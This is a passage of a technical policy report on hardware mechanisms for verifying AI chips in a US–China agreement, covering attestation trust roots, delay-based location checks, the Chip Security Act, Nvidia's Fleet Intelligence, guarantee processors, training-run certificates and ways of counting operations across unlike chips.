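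Nvidia also offers verification, through its Remote Attestation Service. A customer can run Trustee, an open-source verifier, but in the setup Nvidia describes, Trustee sends the evidence to Nvidia's service for evaluation. A verifier that appears independent can therefore still depend on Nvidia's judgement.

### The Confidential Computing Consortium

American and Chinese companies also work together in the Confidential Computing Consortium, a Linux Foundation project. Its founding premier members were Alibaba, Arm, Google Cloud, Huawei, Intel, Microsoft and Red Hat, according to the Linux Foundation's *Confidential Computing Consortium Establishes Formation with Founding Members and Open Governance Structure* (2019). Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent were among the first general members. AMD and Nvidia joined in June 2020, according to SiliconANGLE's *Accenture, AMD, Facebook and Nvidia sign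 up to advance ‘Confidential Computing’* (2020).

Huawei has more say in the Confidential Computing Consortium than any Chinese company has in Caliptra. The consortium's *Leadership* page lists a Google employee as chair of the governing board and an Nvidia employee as vice-chair. AMD, Intel, Microsoft, Meta, Huawei and TikTok also have seats. Under the consortium's membership rules, a premier member pays $60,000 a year and gets a vote on both the board and the technical council. Approved government bodies can join free but get neither vote.

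The Confidential Computing Consortium supports open-source projects and runs working groups, including one on attestation. Nvidia says it uses software from one of these projects, Veraison, to generate CoRIM files. The consortium's technical council allocated money for 2026 to managing Veraison and to a security audit of SPDM (Confidential Computing Consortium, 2025). The board then approved a smaller budget, so these plans may change.

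This makes the consortium a plausible host for verifier code that both states could inspect and run. It would be less suited to deciding which chips to trust, because companies that make the chips are on its board.

### One check in each direction

Alibaba Cloud's *Build a heterogeneous confidential computing environment*, updated in March 2026, documents a real check of Nvidia GPUs in Beijing. The customer installs Nvidia's driver, then gets the attestation software from an Alibaba repository. The software sends the GPU a standard challenge and downloads signed reference files for the driver and the VBIOS. It then compares the GPU's measurements with those files and reports that the GPU is in the expected state.

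The software checks whether a certificate is still valid by querying an Alibaba service through OCSP, a standard protocol for such checks. The software turns off the random number that would prove the answer is fresh, so someone who controlled the connection could replay an old "not revoked" answer until it expired. The whole check runs inside a virtual machine protected by an Intel processor, so the customer has to trust Intel too.

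There seems to be no comparable public example of an American verifier checking a Huawei Ascend accelerator. Huawei does have some of the parts needed for such a check in its other products. Huawei Cloud's *Document Signature Verification* describes attestation documents that use the same encoding and signature formats as CoRIM, with certificates from Huawei's own authority. For Ascend, Huawei has a tool that checks software package signatures and updates the list of revoked certificates.

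Huawei also has an open-source attestation service for servers with its Kunpeng processors. The service can extract reference values automatically, according to the Trusted Computing Group's *Huawei launches open-source Kunpeng Security Libraries project to enable trusted computing* (2022). This is convenient for an administrator who knows the server is clean when it arrives. A foreign inspector could not rely on values taken from the server under inspection, because if its firmware had been altered from the start, the reference value would be the hash of the altered firmware. Attestation of PCIe devices, the category that includes most accelerators, was still in early design in 2022.

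The table lists what each verifier would have to accept if it relied on the other side for everything. The Huawei column is partly hypothetical.

| Item | US verifier, Huawei chip | Chinese verifier, Nvidia chip | What a dishonest supplier could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root key and device certificates | Huawei's | Nvidia's | Certify a key that is not in any chip, so that an ordinary server can pose as an accelerator |
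| Assurance that the root of trust measures correctly | Huawei's | Nvidia's | Build a chip that always reports the approved hash |
| Reference values and the key that signs them | Huawei's firmware files | Nvidia's driver and VBIOS files | Approve firmware in which the governance feature is missing or has a hidden off switch |
| Service that distributes the files | Huawei's, if it built one | Nvidia's central service | Withhold files, supply outdated ones or record who asks |
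| Revocation information | Huawei's list | Nvidia's, perhaps through Alibaba | Keep a stolen key valid or cancel an honest one |
| Verifier software, or a service and the key that signs its results | Huawei's | Nvidia's | Report that any chip has passed |
| Keys and reference values for the server's processor, if it runs the monitoring software | Huawei's, for a Kunpeng server | Intel's or AMD's | Hide changes to the monitoring software |

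These powers are most dangerous when the chip's maker and its owner are on the same side. If American inspectors checked Nvidia chips in a Chinese data centre, a dishonest owner would have to find a flaw or extract a key to deceive them, whereas if they checked Huawei chips there, Huawei could give the owner a certified key. A Chinese customer who checks Nvidia chips in Beijing worries instead that Nvidia might have hidden something from its buyers.

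### Five remedies compared

Each of the main remedies removes some of these powers.

| Remedy | What it prevents | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Each state runs its own verifier | False results from the other side's verifier | The maker's keys and reference values |
| Both states sign the reference values | One side approving firmware alone | Flaws that the other side missed; copied keys |
| Append-only public logs | Secret firmware versions and certificates; later denials | Bad firmware published openly; copied keys |
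| Two independent roots of trust on one chip | Forgery by someone who holds only one root's keys | False measurements sent to both roots; hidden circuits |
| Firmware that both sides can rebuild | A mismatch between the disclosed source code and the approved firmware | Flaws hidden in the source; anything fixed in silicon |

State-run verifiers are the easiest to introduce, since neither state needs the other's permission to write one. Keeping local copies of the reference files also lets a state check chips without revealing to the maker which ones it is checking. Some tools already exist. The NSA's *CoRIM* page describes a program for creating reference files in this format. In China, UnionPay and Ant Group led a project, with Huawei among the participants, that connected five confidential-computing platforms through one attestation framework, according to AntTech's *Research Report on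 Interoperability of Heterogeneous Trusted Execution Environments*.

CoRIM already lets several authorities sign the same file independently, and lets one authority sign it with several algorithms. But the draft requires only the creator's signature, so an agreement would have to require verifiers to reject any file that lacked the other state's signature. The second signature also means little if the agency providing it has seen only a hash of the firmware. Its engineers need the firmware itself, and preferably the source code, to judge what they are approving.

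A public log would make secret exceptions harder. The makers would enter every firmware hash and device certificate, and verifiers would refuse anything that was not in the log. For a log with four entries, whose hashes are *h*₁ to *h*₄, the operator calculates and signs one summary value:

*R* = H(H(*h*₁ ‖ *h*₂) ‖ H(*h*₃ ‖ *h*₄))

To prove that the third entry is in the log, the operator sends *h*₄ and H(*h*₁ ‖ *h*₂). The verifier combines them with *h*₃ and checks that the result is *R*. Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof, so a log with a million entries needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. A similar proof shows that a newer log still contains everything in an older one. Web browsers already use logs of this kind to expose wrongly issued website certificates.

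A dishonest operator could still show Washington one log and Beijing another. To catch this, both governments would keep full copies of the log and regularly compare their values of *R*. If Huawei then certified extra keys, the log would contain more certificates than the number of chips Huawei had declared. A copied key would not show up in the log, because the copy uses the same certificate as the genuine chip.

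Requiring two roots of trust would address copied keys more directly. An accelerator could contain both Caliptra and a Chinese design, and inspectors would accept only reports signed by both. Some companies have a related complaint about servers. CNCF (2025), a cloud software foundation, notes that attestation with Intel's and AMD's protected virtual machines ties customers to the processor maker's root of trust, and asks whether customers can partly separate attestation from that root.

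On an accelerator, though, one company would still lay out the whole chip. That company could send the same false measurement to both roots, or add a circuit that copied the rival's key. Each state should therefore certify the key of its own root and have that root generate the key internally. Inspectors would also have to protect the public key on its way out of the factory. Birkholz and colleagues warn that an attacker could otherwise get a different key certified. Even then, an owner with a well-equipped laboratory might physically extract both keys.

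Reviewers can best see what they are approving when they can rebuild the firmware themselves. The maker gives both states the source code, the build instructions and the exact versions of the tools. Each state compiles the code and should get the same file, bit for bit, apart from the maker's signature. If the hashes match, the approved firmware came from the source that reviewers read. Reviewers can still miss a hidden flaw, and a compromised compiler could insert the same hidden function in both builds unless the states also checked the compiler.

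This is probably also the hardest remedy for companies to accept, since Nvidia and Huawei would have to show closed firmware to each other's governments. They could limit the disclosure to the firmware that implements the governance features and anything that could interfere with it. State-run verifiers and public logs require far smaller concessions, so they are a sensible place to start, but they can't replace examining the firmware and the chip.

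### Updates and revocation

Joint approval is slow, and security updates are often urgent. Suppose a maker releases firmware every week and the two states take 30 days to approve each version. By the time they approve version 7, the maker has released versions 8 to 11. A data centre that always installs the newest version would fail every inspection, while one that waits for approval would run firmware with publicly known flaws.

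In CoRIM, a reference value can be a minimum security version number instead of an exact hash. The states could, for example, approve every version numbered 7 or higher. This would remove the delay, but firmware without the location check would also pass if the maker numbered it 7 or higher.

Keeping the governance firmware small and measuring it separately would be safer. The two states would jointly approve only that part, and the maker could update the rest every week. The chip's hardware would have to stop the other firmware from interfering with it, or a routine update could disable the governance feature. For urgent fixes to the governance firmware, the states could allow provisional use for 30 days if the maker had already logged the new version and disclosed its source code. A maker could abuse this by issuing a new "urgent" version every month, so the agreement would also need to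 limit how often it could do so.

If both states must agree to withdraw an approval, the one that benefits from a flaw can keep the flawed version on the approved list. If either can act alone, it can withdraw approval of every version and make all the other side's chips fail verification. One compromise would let either state suspend a version for a fixed period, during which chips running it may keep working but are subject to physical inspection.

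Revoking a device's certificate is more drastic, because it cancels the chip's identity instead of one firmware version. Makers need this power in case a key leaks. But if the US government ordered Nvidia to revoke the certificates of all its GPUs in China, a Chinese verifier that followed Nvidia's revocation list would reject them all. If the GPUs also needed a valid attestation to renew an operating licence, they would stop working. Huawei could also revoke its chips' certificates shortly before an American inspection and blame a leak.

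Switching off the revocation service could have the same effect. If a verifier fails every check when the service doesn't respond, the maker can block all its checks, but if it passes them, an attacker with a stolen key can block the revocation warning. Signed revocation lists with expiry dates reduce the dependence on a live service because each state can keep a copy, though someone must still sign a new list before the old one expires.

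The inspectors' own register of chip keys gives better protection. With it, they could treat a maker's revocation as a warning and carry out an inspection within a set number of days, instead of automatically cancelling the chip's identity. The register must also record replacements, because otherwise the inspected side could present a new chip as a repair and leave the old one running elsewhere.

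## Location verification written as a common feature

Inspectors can use a register of keys to identify which accelerator answered a challenge, but not where it is. A location check estimates where it is by timing the answer. This is the governance feature closest to becoming law, because the Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, includes it among the ways to detect the smuggling of AI chips to China. It is probably also the easiest feature for makers to share, since it relies mainly on the speed of light and on identity keys that many chips already have.

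### How a delay limits the distance

A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs the number and returns it. If the round trip takes time *T*, the chip spends time *p* on processing, and the signal travels at speed *v*, the distance *d* between them has an upper limit:

*d* ≤ *v* × (*T* − *p*) / 2

Light covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre and 300 in a vacuum.

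| Round trip | Processing time subtracted | Limit at fibre speed | Limit at light speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 0 | 1,000 km | 1,500 km |
| 10 ms | 4 ms | 600 km | 900 km |
| 1 ms | 0 | 100 km | 150 km |

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives the example of a chip that should be in Malaysia. If the chip responds to a landmark in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 kilometres away. China's island province of Hainan is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip can't be there or on the Chinese mainland.

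A fast reply proves that the chip is near, because its owner cannot make a signal travel faster than light. The owner can delay a reply, however, so a slow one could come from anywhere.

Export enforcers may accept fibre speed for their calculations, since ordinary internet traffic travels through cables that rarely run straight. But a state could build a private microwave link, which carries signals at nearly the speed of light in a vacuum. An agreement between rival states should therefore use the higher speed, even though this expands the area that could contain the chip by a factor of 2.25.

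Processing time is harder to agree on. If the verifier subtracts 4 milliseconds for processing but a newer chip can sign its response in 1 millisecond, that chip could be up to 450 kilometres farther away than the verifier calculates. The verifier can therefore safely subtract only the time that the fastest chip from any maker needs, which makes slower chips look farther away than they are.

A common specification could avoid this by moving the signature out of the timed part, a technique that cryptographers call distance bounding:

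1. The chip picks a secret random number *r* and sends a signed hash of it.
2. The landmark starts its clock and sends its own random number *n*.
3. The chip immediately returns *n* ⊕ *r*, a bit-by-bit combination that takes almost no time to compute, and the landmark stops its clock.
4. The chip reveals *r* and signs the whole exchange, with no time pressure.

An accomplice near the landmark can't answer in step 3 without knowing *r*, which must stay inside the chip until *n* arrives. At light speed, each microsecond of remaining delay adds only 150 metres to the limit. But most accelerators can't send or receive network messages directly. According to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an undated outline of how to build such a system, the server's main processor has to relay the messages, which adds a delay that varies between servers.

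### More landmarks, and what field trials found

Using several landmarks narrows the area where a chip could be. If two landmarks 1,500 kilometres apart each show that the chip is within 1,000 kilometres, it must be where the 1,000-kilometre circles around them overlap. The overlap is 500 kilometres wide and about 1,320 kilometres long, and covers roughly a seventh of the area of one circle.

In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) tested the network side of location verification on rented Nvidia GPUs, using the speed of signals in fibre for their calculations. They also checked whether network delays could rule out 11 false locations. *Location Verification for AI Chips* cites two earlier studies of ordinary internet servers.

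| Test | Landmarks that replied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| B200 GPU | 169 | Within 44 km of the claimed site; all 11 false locations ruled out |
| V100 GPU | 167 | Within 270 km; all 11 ruled out |
| Rented GPU with few landmarks | 30 | Tightest limit 3,168 km; 9 of 11 ruled out |
| Servers in Europe | 80 | Within 100 km |
| Servers in the United States | 450 | Similar to Europe |

The number of landmarks matters less than having one nearby. In the B200 test, the closest landmark responded in 0.79 milliseconds, which alone placed the chip within 79 kilometres of it. With only 30 landmarks, the delays could not distinguish Sofia, the claimed site, from Reykjavik. One of the 169 landmarks in the B200 test gave a physically impossible delay because its registered position was wrong, and Alpay and Alpay had to discard it.

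These tests timed the host computer's network connection, not a signed reply from the GPU. They show how well internet timing can locate a cooperative computer, but a smuggler could have a computer in Sofia answer for a GPU elsewhere. Alpay and Alpay propose to prevent this by recognising each GPU from tiny differences in its memory timing, which would not require a key from the maker. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that a rudimentary prototype using the chip's attestation key has worked on Nvidia's H100.

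The system would be cheap. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing the firmware would cost under $1 million and the landmark network would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 landmarks would give good accuracy worldwide.

A location check works only while the chip is running and connected, so it can't detect a theft from a warehouse until someone plugs the chip in. It also needs dense coverage near sensitive borders, such as those between Taiwan and China or the two Koreas. Inside China, internet filtering and the layout of the network may lengthen delays. The outline treats this as a minor problem for export control, which only needs to confirm that chips are still in permitted countries. It would be a major problem for an agreement between the United States and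 China, because chips in Chinese data centres would need checking too.

### What the common text would have to fix

Makers could keep their own circuits and firmware, but any landmark would have to be able to query any maker's chip and process the response in the same way.

| Item | What the specification would fix | What the maker could choose |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge | Message layout, length of the random numbers, permitted signature algorithms | Which part of the chip or board handles it |
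| Response time | The longest permitted delay inside the server and chip, and the speed used in the formula | How to meet the limit |
| Key binding | A reply signed with the key in the chip's certificate, together with its firmware measurements | How to store and protect the key, above a minimum level |
| Landmarks | Who may run them, how close they must be to a declared site, and how to check their positions | Nothing |
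| Reporting | How often each chip must answer, and how many failures lead to an inspection | How the chip's software schedules retries |

The longer a chip takes to respond, the closer the landmark must be. To show that a chip is within 100 kilometres, assuming signals travel at light speed, a landmark must receive the chip's answer within 0.67 milliseconds of sending its request. If they are connected by 40 kilometres of fibre, the signal spends 0.4 milliseconds in the cable. That leaves 0.27 milliseconds for the network equipment, the server and the chip, whereas SPDM allows a device up to 100 milliseconds to answer even a simple request.

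Key binding protects against lookalike substitutes. US prosecutors allege that people connected with the server maker Super Micro smuggled servers to China and showed inspectors non-working replicas with the right serial-number stickers. Such replicas could not have signed a challenge. The key needs strong protection, though, because an owner who extracted it could put it in an ordinary computer at the approved address and move the chip elsewhere. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* argues that better physical protection of this key would make location checks much more trustworthy than those on existing chips.

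The reporting rule has to allow for bad connections. Suppose chips that are where they should be miss the time limit in 5 per cent of checks. With 100,000 chips and one check a day, inspectors would get 5,000 false alarms daily. If they responded only to three misses in a row, the number would fall to about 12 a day, provided the misses were independent. Congestion can last for hours, so the three checks should be spaced well apart. The interval also determines how long a chip can be elsewhere unnoticed. Unpredictable check times would make it riskier to move a chip between checks.

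Two individual drafts submitted to the IETF, which has not adopted either, cover formats for reporting location. Krishnan, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Proof of Environment Attestation Profile*, combine a location and a computer's measurements in one statement signed by its TPM. They warn that a TPM will sign a false location if someone has spoofed the sensor, and they leave limits on round-trip times to future profiles. Richardson (2026), in *Geographic Attestation Results*, defines how a verifier reports its conclusion, from the country down to the position in a rack, but deliberately doesn't standardise how to measure location. The timed exchange itself still needs a common specification.

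Richardson's format identifies countries by their ISO codes. That could cause a dispute between the United States and China, since the ISO list gives Taiwan its own code but describes it as a province of China. A specification for both countries could avoid this by reporting whether a chip is at a numbered, declared site.

### The Chip Security Act

The bill began with a promise of standards. According to its full title in the U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025), the version introduced in May 2025, its purpose was to make the Secretary of Commerce "issue standards with respect to chip security mechanisms". A revised draft from July, the U.S. House's *Chip Security Act* (2025), kept that title and listed four kinds of mechanism:

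- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site
- periodic certifications by a US-based company that keeps secure control of the chips
- "ping-based location verification" through a trusted landmark server
- other methods that the Secretary finds can verify location with significant confidence

Despite the title, the draft would have required exported chips to have a location verification mechanism but would not have ordered Commerce to write a common protocol. Nvidia and AMD could each have complied with a system that the other's servers couldn't use.

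The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a later version on 26 March 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). That version still treats location checks as one option among several. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) lists on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers among the options, and estimates that the government would need ten more staff and $12 million up to 2031. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the text calls for "periodic" audits instead of random ones, so a dishonest owner might have time to prepare. The first mechanisms are due one year after the bill becomes law, up from 180 days in the May 2025 version.

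In June Representative Bill Huizenga, the bill's sponsor, offered similar text as an addition to the annual defence bill. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would let Commerce require different mechanisms in different regions and from different companies, which works against a common specification. It also does not direct Commerce to require:

- a kill switch or a geofencing mechanism (one that restricts a chip by location)
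- a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware
- any mechanism for chips inside the United States

These limits favour a firmware update that measures delay, but they leave out the stronger key protection needed against a state-level opponent. Because the bill exempts chips in the United States, it creates no mechanism that China could use to check American data centres.

The measure was not yet law in early December 2026. In mid-November Rehman wrote that lawmakers were still negotiating it as part of the defence bill, with the final text expected in December. According to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the first time on 3 December for a group of bills restricting chip sales to China. Committee members want those bills included in the defence bill.

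### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, announced in December 2025, can already do part of this. Data centre operators install it to monitor the health and inventory of their GPUs. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*, citing Reuters, reports that the software measures the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers and uses the GPUs' confidential-computing functions. PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech* adds that Nvidia planned to offer it first for Blackwell GPUs, which have better attestation than earlier generations.

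On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it will require Fleet Intelligence for "neoclouds" (specialist companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States. Customers can use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export control agency. It covers more than 100,000 GPUs, equal to about half a per cent of the world's frontier AI chips. Nvidia also continues to visit customers' sites to check on chips after delivery.

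Other makers could build the same function, since it needs a chip with an identity key, a software agent on the server and a network of landmarks, none of which is unique to Nvidia. But in the design that The Decoder describes, Nvidia makes the chip, writes the agent and runs the landmark servers that do the timing. To make this a common feature, Nvidia would have to let other parties query its GPUs directly from their own landmarks and keep the raw measurements themselves.

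Because the operator installs the software, a smuggler can leave it out. The chip then sends no reports, and their absence is useful only if someone has a list of the chips that should be reporting. Huizenga's text would allow Commerce to keep such a list but not require it to.

### The dispute over feasibility

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor and former particle physicist who has designed chips, gave a different account in an interview MIT Technology Review published on 12 November. He said Nvidia's representatives never put anything in writing, but in technical discussions their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking*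 (2026) reports that Nvidia did not answer the magazine's requests for comment.

Foster wants the bill to pass, and nobody else has confirmed the conversation. But other evidence also suggests that location verification is feasible. Independent experts told Reuters that much of the technology was already in Nvidia's chips (*US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*). A former Intel firmware engineer told AI Frontiers that the update would not be much work. The association's "untested" label is also harder to defend now that Nvidia has software in use on 100,000 GPUs and presents it as a tool against smuggling.

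The association may still be right about a stricter requirement. Locating the chips of a willing customer is clearly feasible. Catching an owner who tampers with the server or extracts a key is much harder, and none of the trials attempted it. Avellar and Grunewald expect some owners could evade the check, for instance by using private fibre to shorten delays or taking over a landmark. They argue the check is still worthwhile if it makes smuggling more expensive. That is a reasonable standard for export control, but too low for a treaty under which a state might hide thousands of chips.

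### China's suspicions, and landmarks run by both sides

China has already objected to this kind of feature. In the summer of 2025, its cyber regulator summoned Nvidia over "serious security issues" with the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The regulator claimed US AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips have location tracking and can be shut down remotely, according to a news report quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025).

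Nvidia denied that the H20 had a hidden tracker. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, published a statement titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.*, which argued that optional software under the user's control is not a hardware backdoor. Four months later Nvidia announced its location software as an option for customers, and it has now decided to make the software compulsory for some customers. This makes the distinction between optional software and imposed tracking less reassuring to a Chinese buyer, though it doesn't show that the H20 had a hidden tracker.

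A common specification would remove part of the concern. The location check would be public, and a data centre's firewall could block all messages except those sent to listed landmarks in the agreed format. But even these short messages could leak data, because ECDSA and SM2 signatures both contain a random number that anyone with the private key can recover. A maker that kept a copy of the private key could build a chip that leaks a 256-bit encryption key through that number in a single reply.

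Both states would also want to run landmarks. A dishonest operator can report a round trip of 1 millisecond when it took 20, so each state should rely only on distances measured by its own landmarks. *Location Verification for AI Chips* proposes a method that tolerates some compromised landmarks, but the method would not settle a disagreement if each side ran half of them.

American landmarks would therefore have to be close to Chinese data centres, and Chinese landmarks close to American ones. Each government might refuse to let the other connect equipment there. They could instead put a sealed cabinet at each site, containing one landmark from each side, and inspectors would check it on their visits. The host country would still control the cables and could delay messages to the foreign landmark. Delays could not make a distant chip look near, but they could make every check fail, so the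 other side would need the right to inspect after repeated failures.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that a chip at a site whose location is secret could time the exchange itself and report only that it is in an allowed area. The landmark would not need to know which chip had contacted it. The verifier would then have to trust the chip's clock and calculation as well as its key, which is difficult when the chip comes from a rival.

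Shared landmarks do not address the regulator's other complaint, remote shutdown, which could be a hidden function outside any specification. American politics may make that fear harder to dismiss. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Foster plans a stricter bill for the new year, under which advanced GPUs would need a licence to operate. If the same firmware handled both the location check and the licence, China would have good reason to reject the location check too. The two features should therefore have separate specifications, so that a state can accept one without the other.

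## Workload reports and usage limits written as common features

An agreement on AI development would mostly concern what owners do with their accelerators, and a location check shows only where the chips are. The agreement might cap the computation that goes into any one model, or let a data centre run existing models but not train new ones. Inspectors would need reports on the chips' workloads to check compliance. Enforcing the rules without inspectors on site would require chips that block prohibited jobs.

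### A second processor that guards the accelerator

The most ambitious design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), a small extra processor beside the accelerator that checks the accelerator's traffic against agreed rules and can block it. An early outline, the *flex HEGs memo* (2024), proposed routing instructions through this processor before the accelerator could load them. Petrie and Aarne (2025) worked out the engineering in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. They call the extra processor a guarantee processor and put it on the only path by which data reaches the accelerator.

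1. The owner declares which accelerators will work together.
2. Each guarantee processor checks the list against its rules, such as a maximum number of chips. In one version it also asks an outside authority for approval.
3. It creates an encryption key and sends it only to the approved chips. Other accelerators can't read the traffic, so they can't join the job.
4. During the job, it records the work and compares it with the rules.
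5. If the job breaks a rule, it stops passing data. Otherwise it can sign a statement that the job complied, without revealing the model.

A sealed enclosure surrounds both chips. If someone opens it, sensors trigger the erasure of the secret keys, and the makers could also design the enclosure to destroy the accelerator.

This arrangement suits rival makers because the guarantee processor can treat the accelerator as a black box. Nvidia and Huawei could publish the whole design of the small processor for every party to audit while keeping their accelerators' designs secret. The closer the processor is to the chip, the more traffic it could monitor, but the faster it would have to work. An H100 exchanges about 3,000 gigabytes a second with its own memory, 900 with neighbouring GPUs over NVLink and 128 over PCIe. Petrie and Aarne consider the network card the most promising part for outsiders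 to modify, but a guarantee processor there could directly monitor only the traffic that leaves the server. They estimate that encrypting all NVLink traffic would take computing power equal to about 3 per cent of an H100's.

For states that can't agree on one trusted processor, Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest using two, one built by each bloc to the same specification. All traffic would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A backdoor in one processor would then be useless without a matching one in the other. The duplication might raise the security overhead from 5 to 10 per cent of the chip's cost, and both sides would still have to trust the enclosure around the circuit that compares the outputs. Either bloc could also sabotage the other's data centres by building a processor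 that could be triggered to give mismatched outputs and lock the devices.

Rule changes create a similar problem. The processor can require signatures from several states before it accepts an update. If it also stops the accelerator when no update arrives for three months, any state whose signature is required can shut the chips down by refusing to sign. Petrie and Aarne discuss a permanent fallback that lets the accelerator run at reduced speed, but nobody could repair a flaw in the fallback without the owners' cooperation.

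### Certificates for a training run

A workload certificate is a signed record of a computation that contains hashes of the model and data instead of the files themselves. It could come from a guarantee processor or from trusted system software on an accelerator with secure boot. A certificate for a training run could combine methods from Petrie and Aarne and from *Verifying International Agreements on AI*:

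*C* = Sign(H(code) ‖ H(data) ‖ H(*W*₀) ‖ H(*W*₁) ‖ … ‖ H(*W*ₙ) ‖ operation count)

*W*₀ is the untrained model, *W*ₙ is the finished one, and the others are snapshots that the system takes during training. The chip signs with a key that its attestation certificate covers.

The inspectors receive only *C*. They pick a stretch of training at random, say from *W*₅ to *W*₆. The developer loads the two snapshots, the code and the relevant data into a small computer cluster that both sides guard. The cluster checks that the files match the hashes in *C*, repeats the stretch of training and compares the result with *W*₆. It then reports only a pass or a fail. To link the certificate to a model in public use, the cluster hashes that model's weights and compares the result with H(*W*ₙ).

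The repeated training won't usually reproduce *W*₆ bit for bit, because accelerators round numbers differently and may add them in a different order. The cluster therefore has to compare the numbers within a tolerance, which the specification would have to set for each pair of chip types.

A developer could also write "training" code that copies finished weights hidden in the training data. Inspectors who reran the code would get the same weights, even though no such training took place. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists checks against this, such as requiring the developer to use a random data order that inspectors can verify, but describes them as heuristics that a new attack might defeat.

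A developer might withhold a certificate. To prevent this, each chip could keep a certificate count that nobody can reset. If the count is 50 and the developer presents 49 certificates, one is missing. Inspectors could also add up the computing time on all the certificates and compare it with the time the chips were running.

### Limits on the traffic between chips

An agreement could make large training runs impractical by slowing the links between chips instead of examining each job. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, lists limits on bandwidth and latency as a way to separate permitted inference (running a finished model) from prohibited training. Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include such limits.

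Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on many groups of chips. After each step, the groups exchange a two-byte correction for every parameter, or 200 gigabytes in total. This takes about 0.2 seconds at NVLink's speed, but 33 minutes with a limit of 0.1 gigabytes a second between groups. Inference needs far less bandwidth. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, put the packaging around each token (a word or part of a word) at about 200 bytes. A group that produces 10,000 tokens a second would therefore send about 0.002 gigabytes a second, 2 per cent of the limit.

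A limit on bandwidth between groups of chips is probably the easiest usage limit to define, because bytes per second mean the same thing on every maker's chips. The specification would also have to set the averaging period and say which links count. Group size is harder to agree on, because a large model needs fast links within the group even for inference. A maker with slower chips needs more of them to serve the same model, so a cap of 64 chips per group would hurt that maker most.

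Training methods that require less frequent communication weaken the limit. If the groups exchanged corrections only once every 500 steps, the 33 minutes would shrink to an average of four seconds per step. The draft treaty also lists limits on numerical precision, meant to distinguish AI from other work, since scientific simulations often need more precision than AI does.

### Counting operations on unlike chips

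Many proposed rules set a threshold in operations, the individual multiplications and additions that go into training a model. Ansari notes that the H100 already has counters for operations, memory accesses and link traffic, but other makers don't have to count the same things. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) names the lack of standard measurement interfaces as an obstacle to governance across different accelerators.

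The amount of work in one operation also differs between chips. An 8-bit multiplication is less exact than a 16-bit one and needs less circuitry. Some chips can skip multiplications by zero if the zeros follow a set pattern (sparsity), and their makers may advertise a speed that counts the skipped multiplications. No chip runs at its peak speed all the time, and the share of that speed it achieves is called its utilisation.

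Take two invented chips. Chip A performs 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, advertised as 4,000 trillion with sparsity, and its owner trains at 40 per cent utilisation without using sparsity. Chip B performs 800 trillion 16-bit operations a second, has no sparsity feature and runs at 50 per cent. Each owner uses 10,000 chips for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The operations that A's owner performs are:

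2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 10,000 × 8.64 × 10⁶ = 6.9 × 10²⁵

| Counting method | Chip A | Chip B | A compared with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertised peak speed × time | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 6.9 × 10²⁵ | 5 times |
| Peak speed without sparsity × time | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 6.9 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 times |
| Operations performed | 6.9 × 10²⁵ | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 2 times |
| Operations performed, with an 8-bit one counted as half | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | Equal |

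If the limit were 10²⁶ operations, A's owner would exceed it under the first two methods and comply under the other two. US export rules use a measure called total processing performance, which weights a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it processes, much as the last row does. This weighting stops seeming fair once developers can train equally good models with 8-bit numbers, because A's owner then gets twice as much useful training for the same official count. Every maker then has a reason to move to even shorter numbers. No unit is neutral, so negotiators would have to choose one and revise it as training methods change.

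A common specification could at least make the operation count independent of each maker's counters. Multiplying an *m* × *k* table of numbers by a *k* × *n* table takes about 2*mkn* operations on any chip. Petrie and Aarne propose a shared language in which software declares each such multiplication, with the table sizes and number format, and the guarantee processor recalculates a random sample to check that the accelerator did the work. The specification could then assign each declared multiplication a fixed count. Each accelerator design would need separate work to translate its maker's low-level programs into that language.

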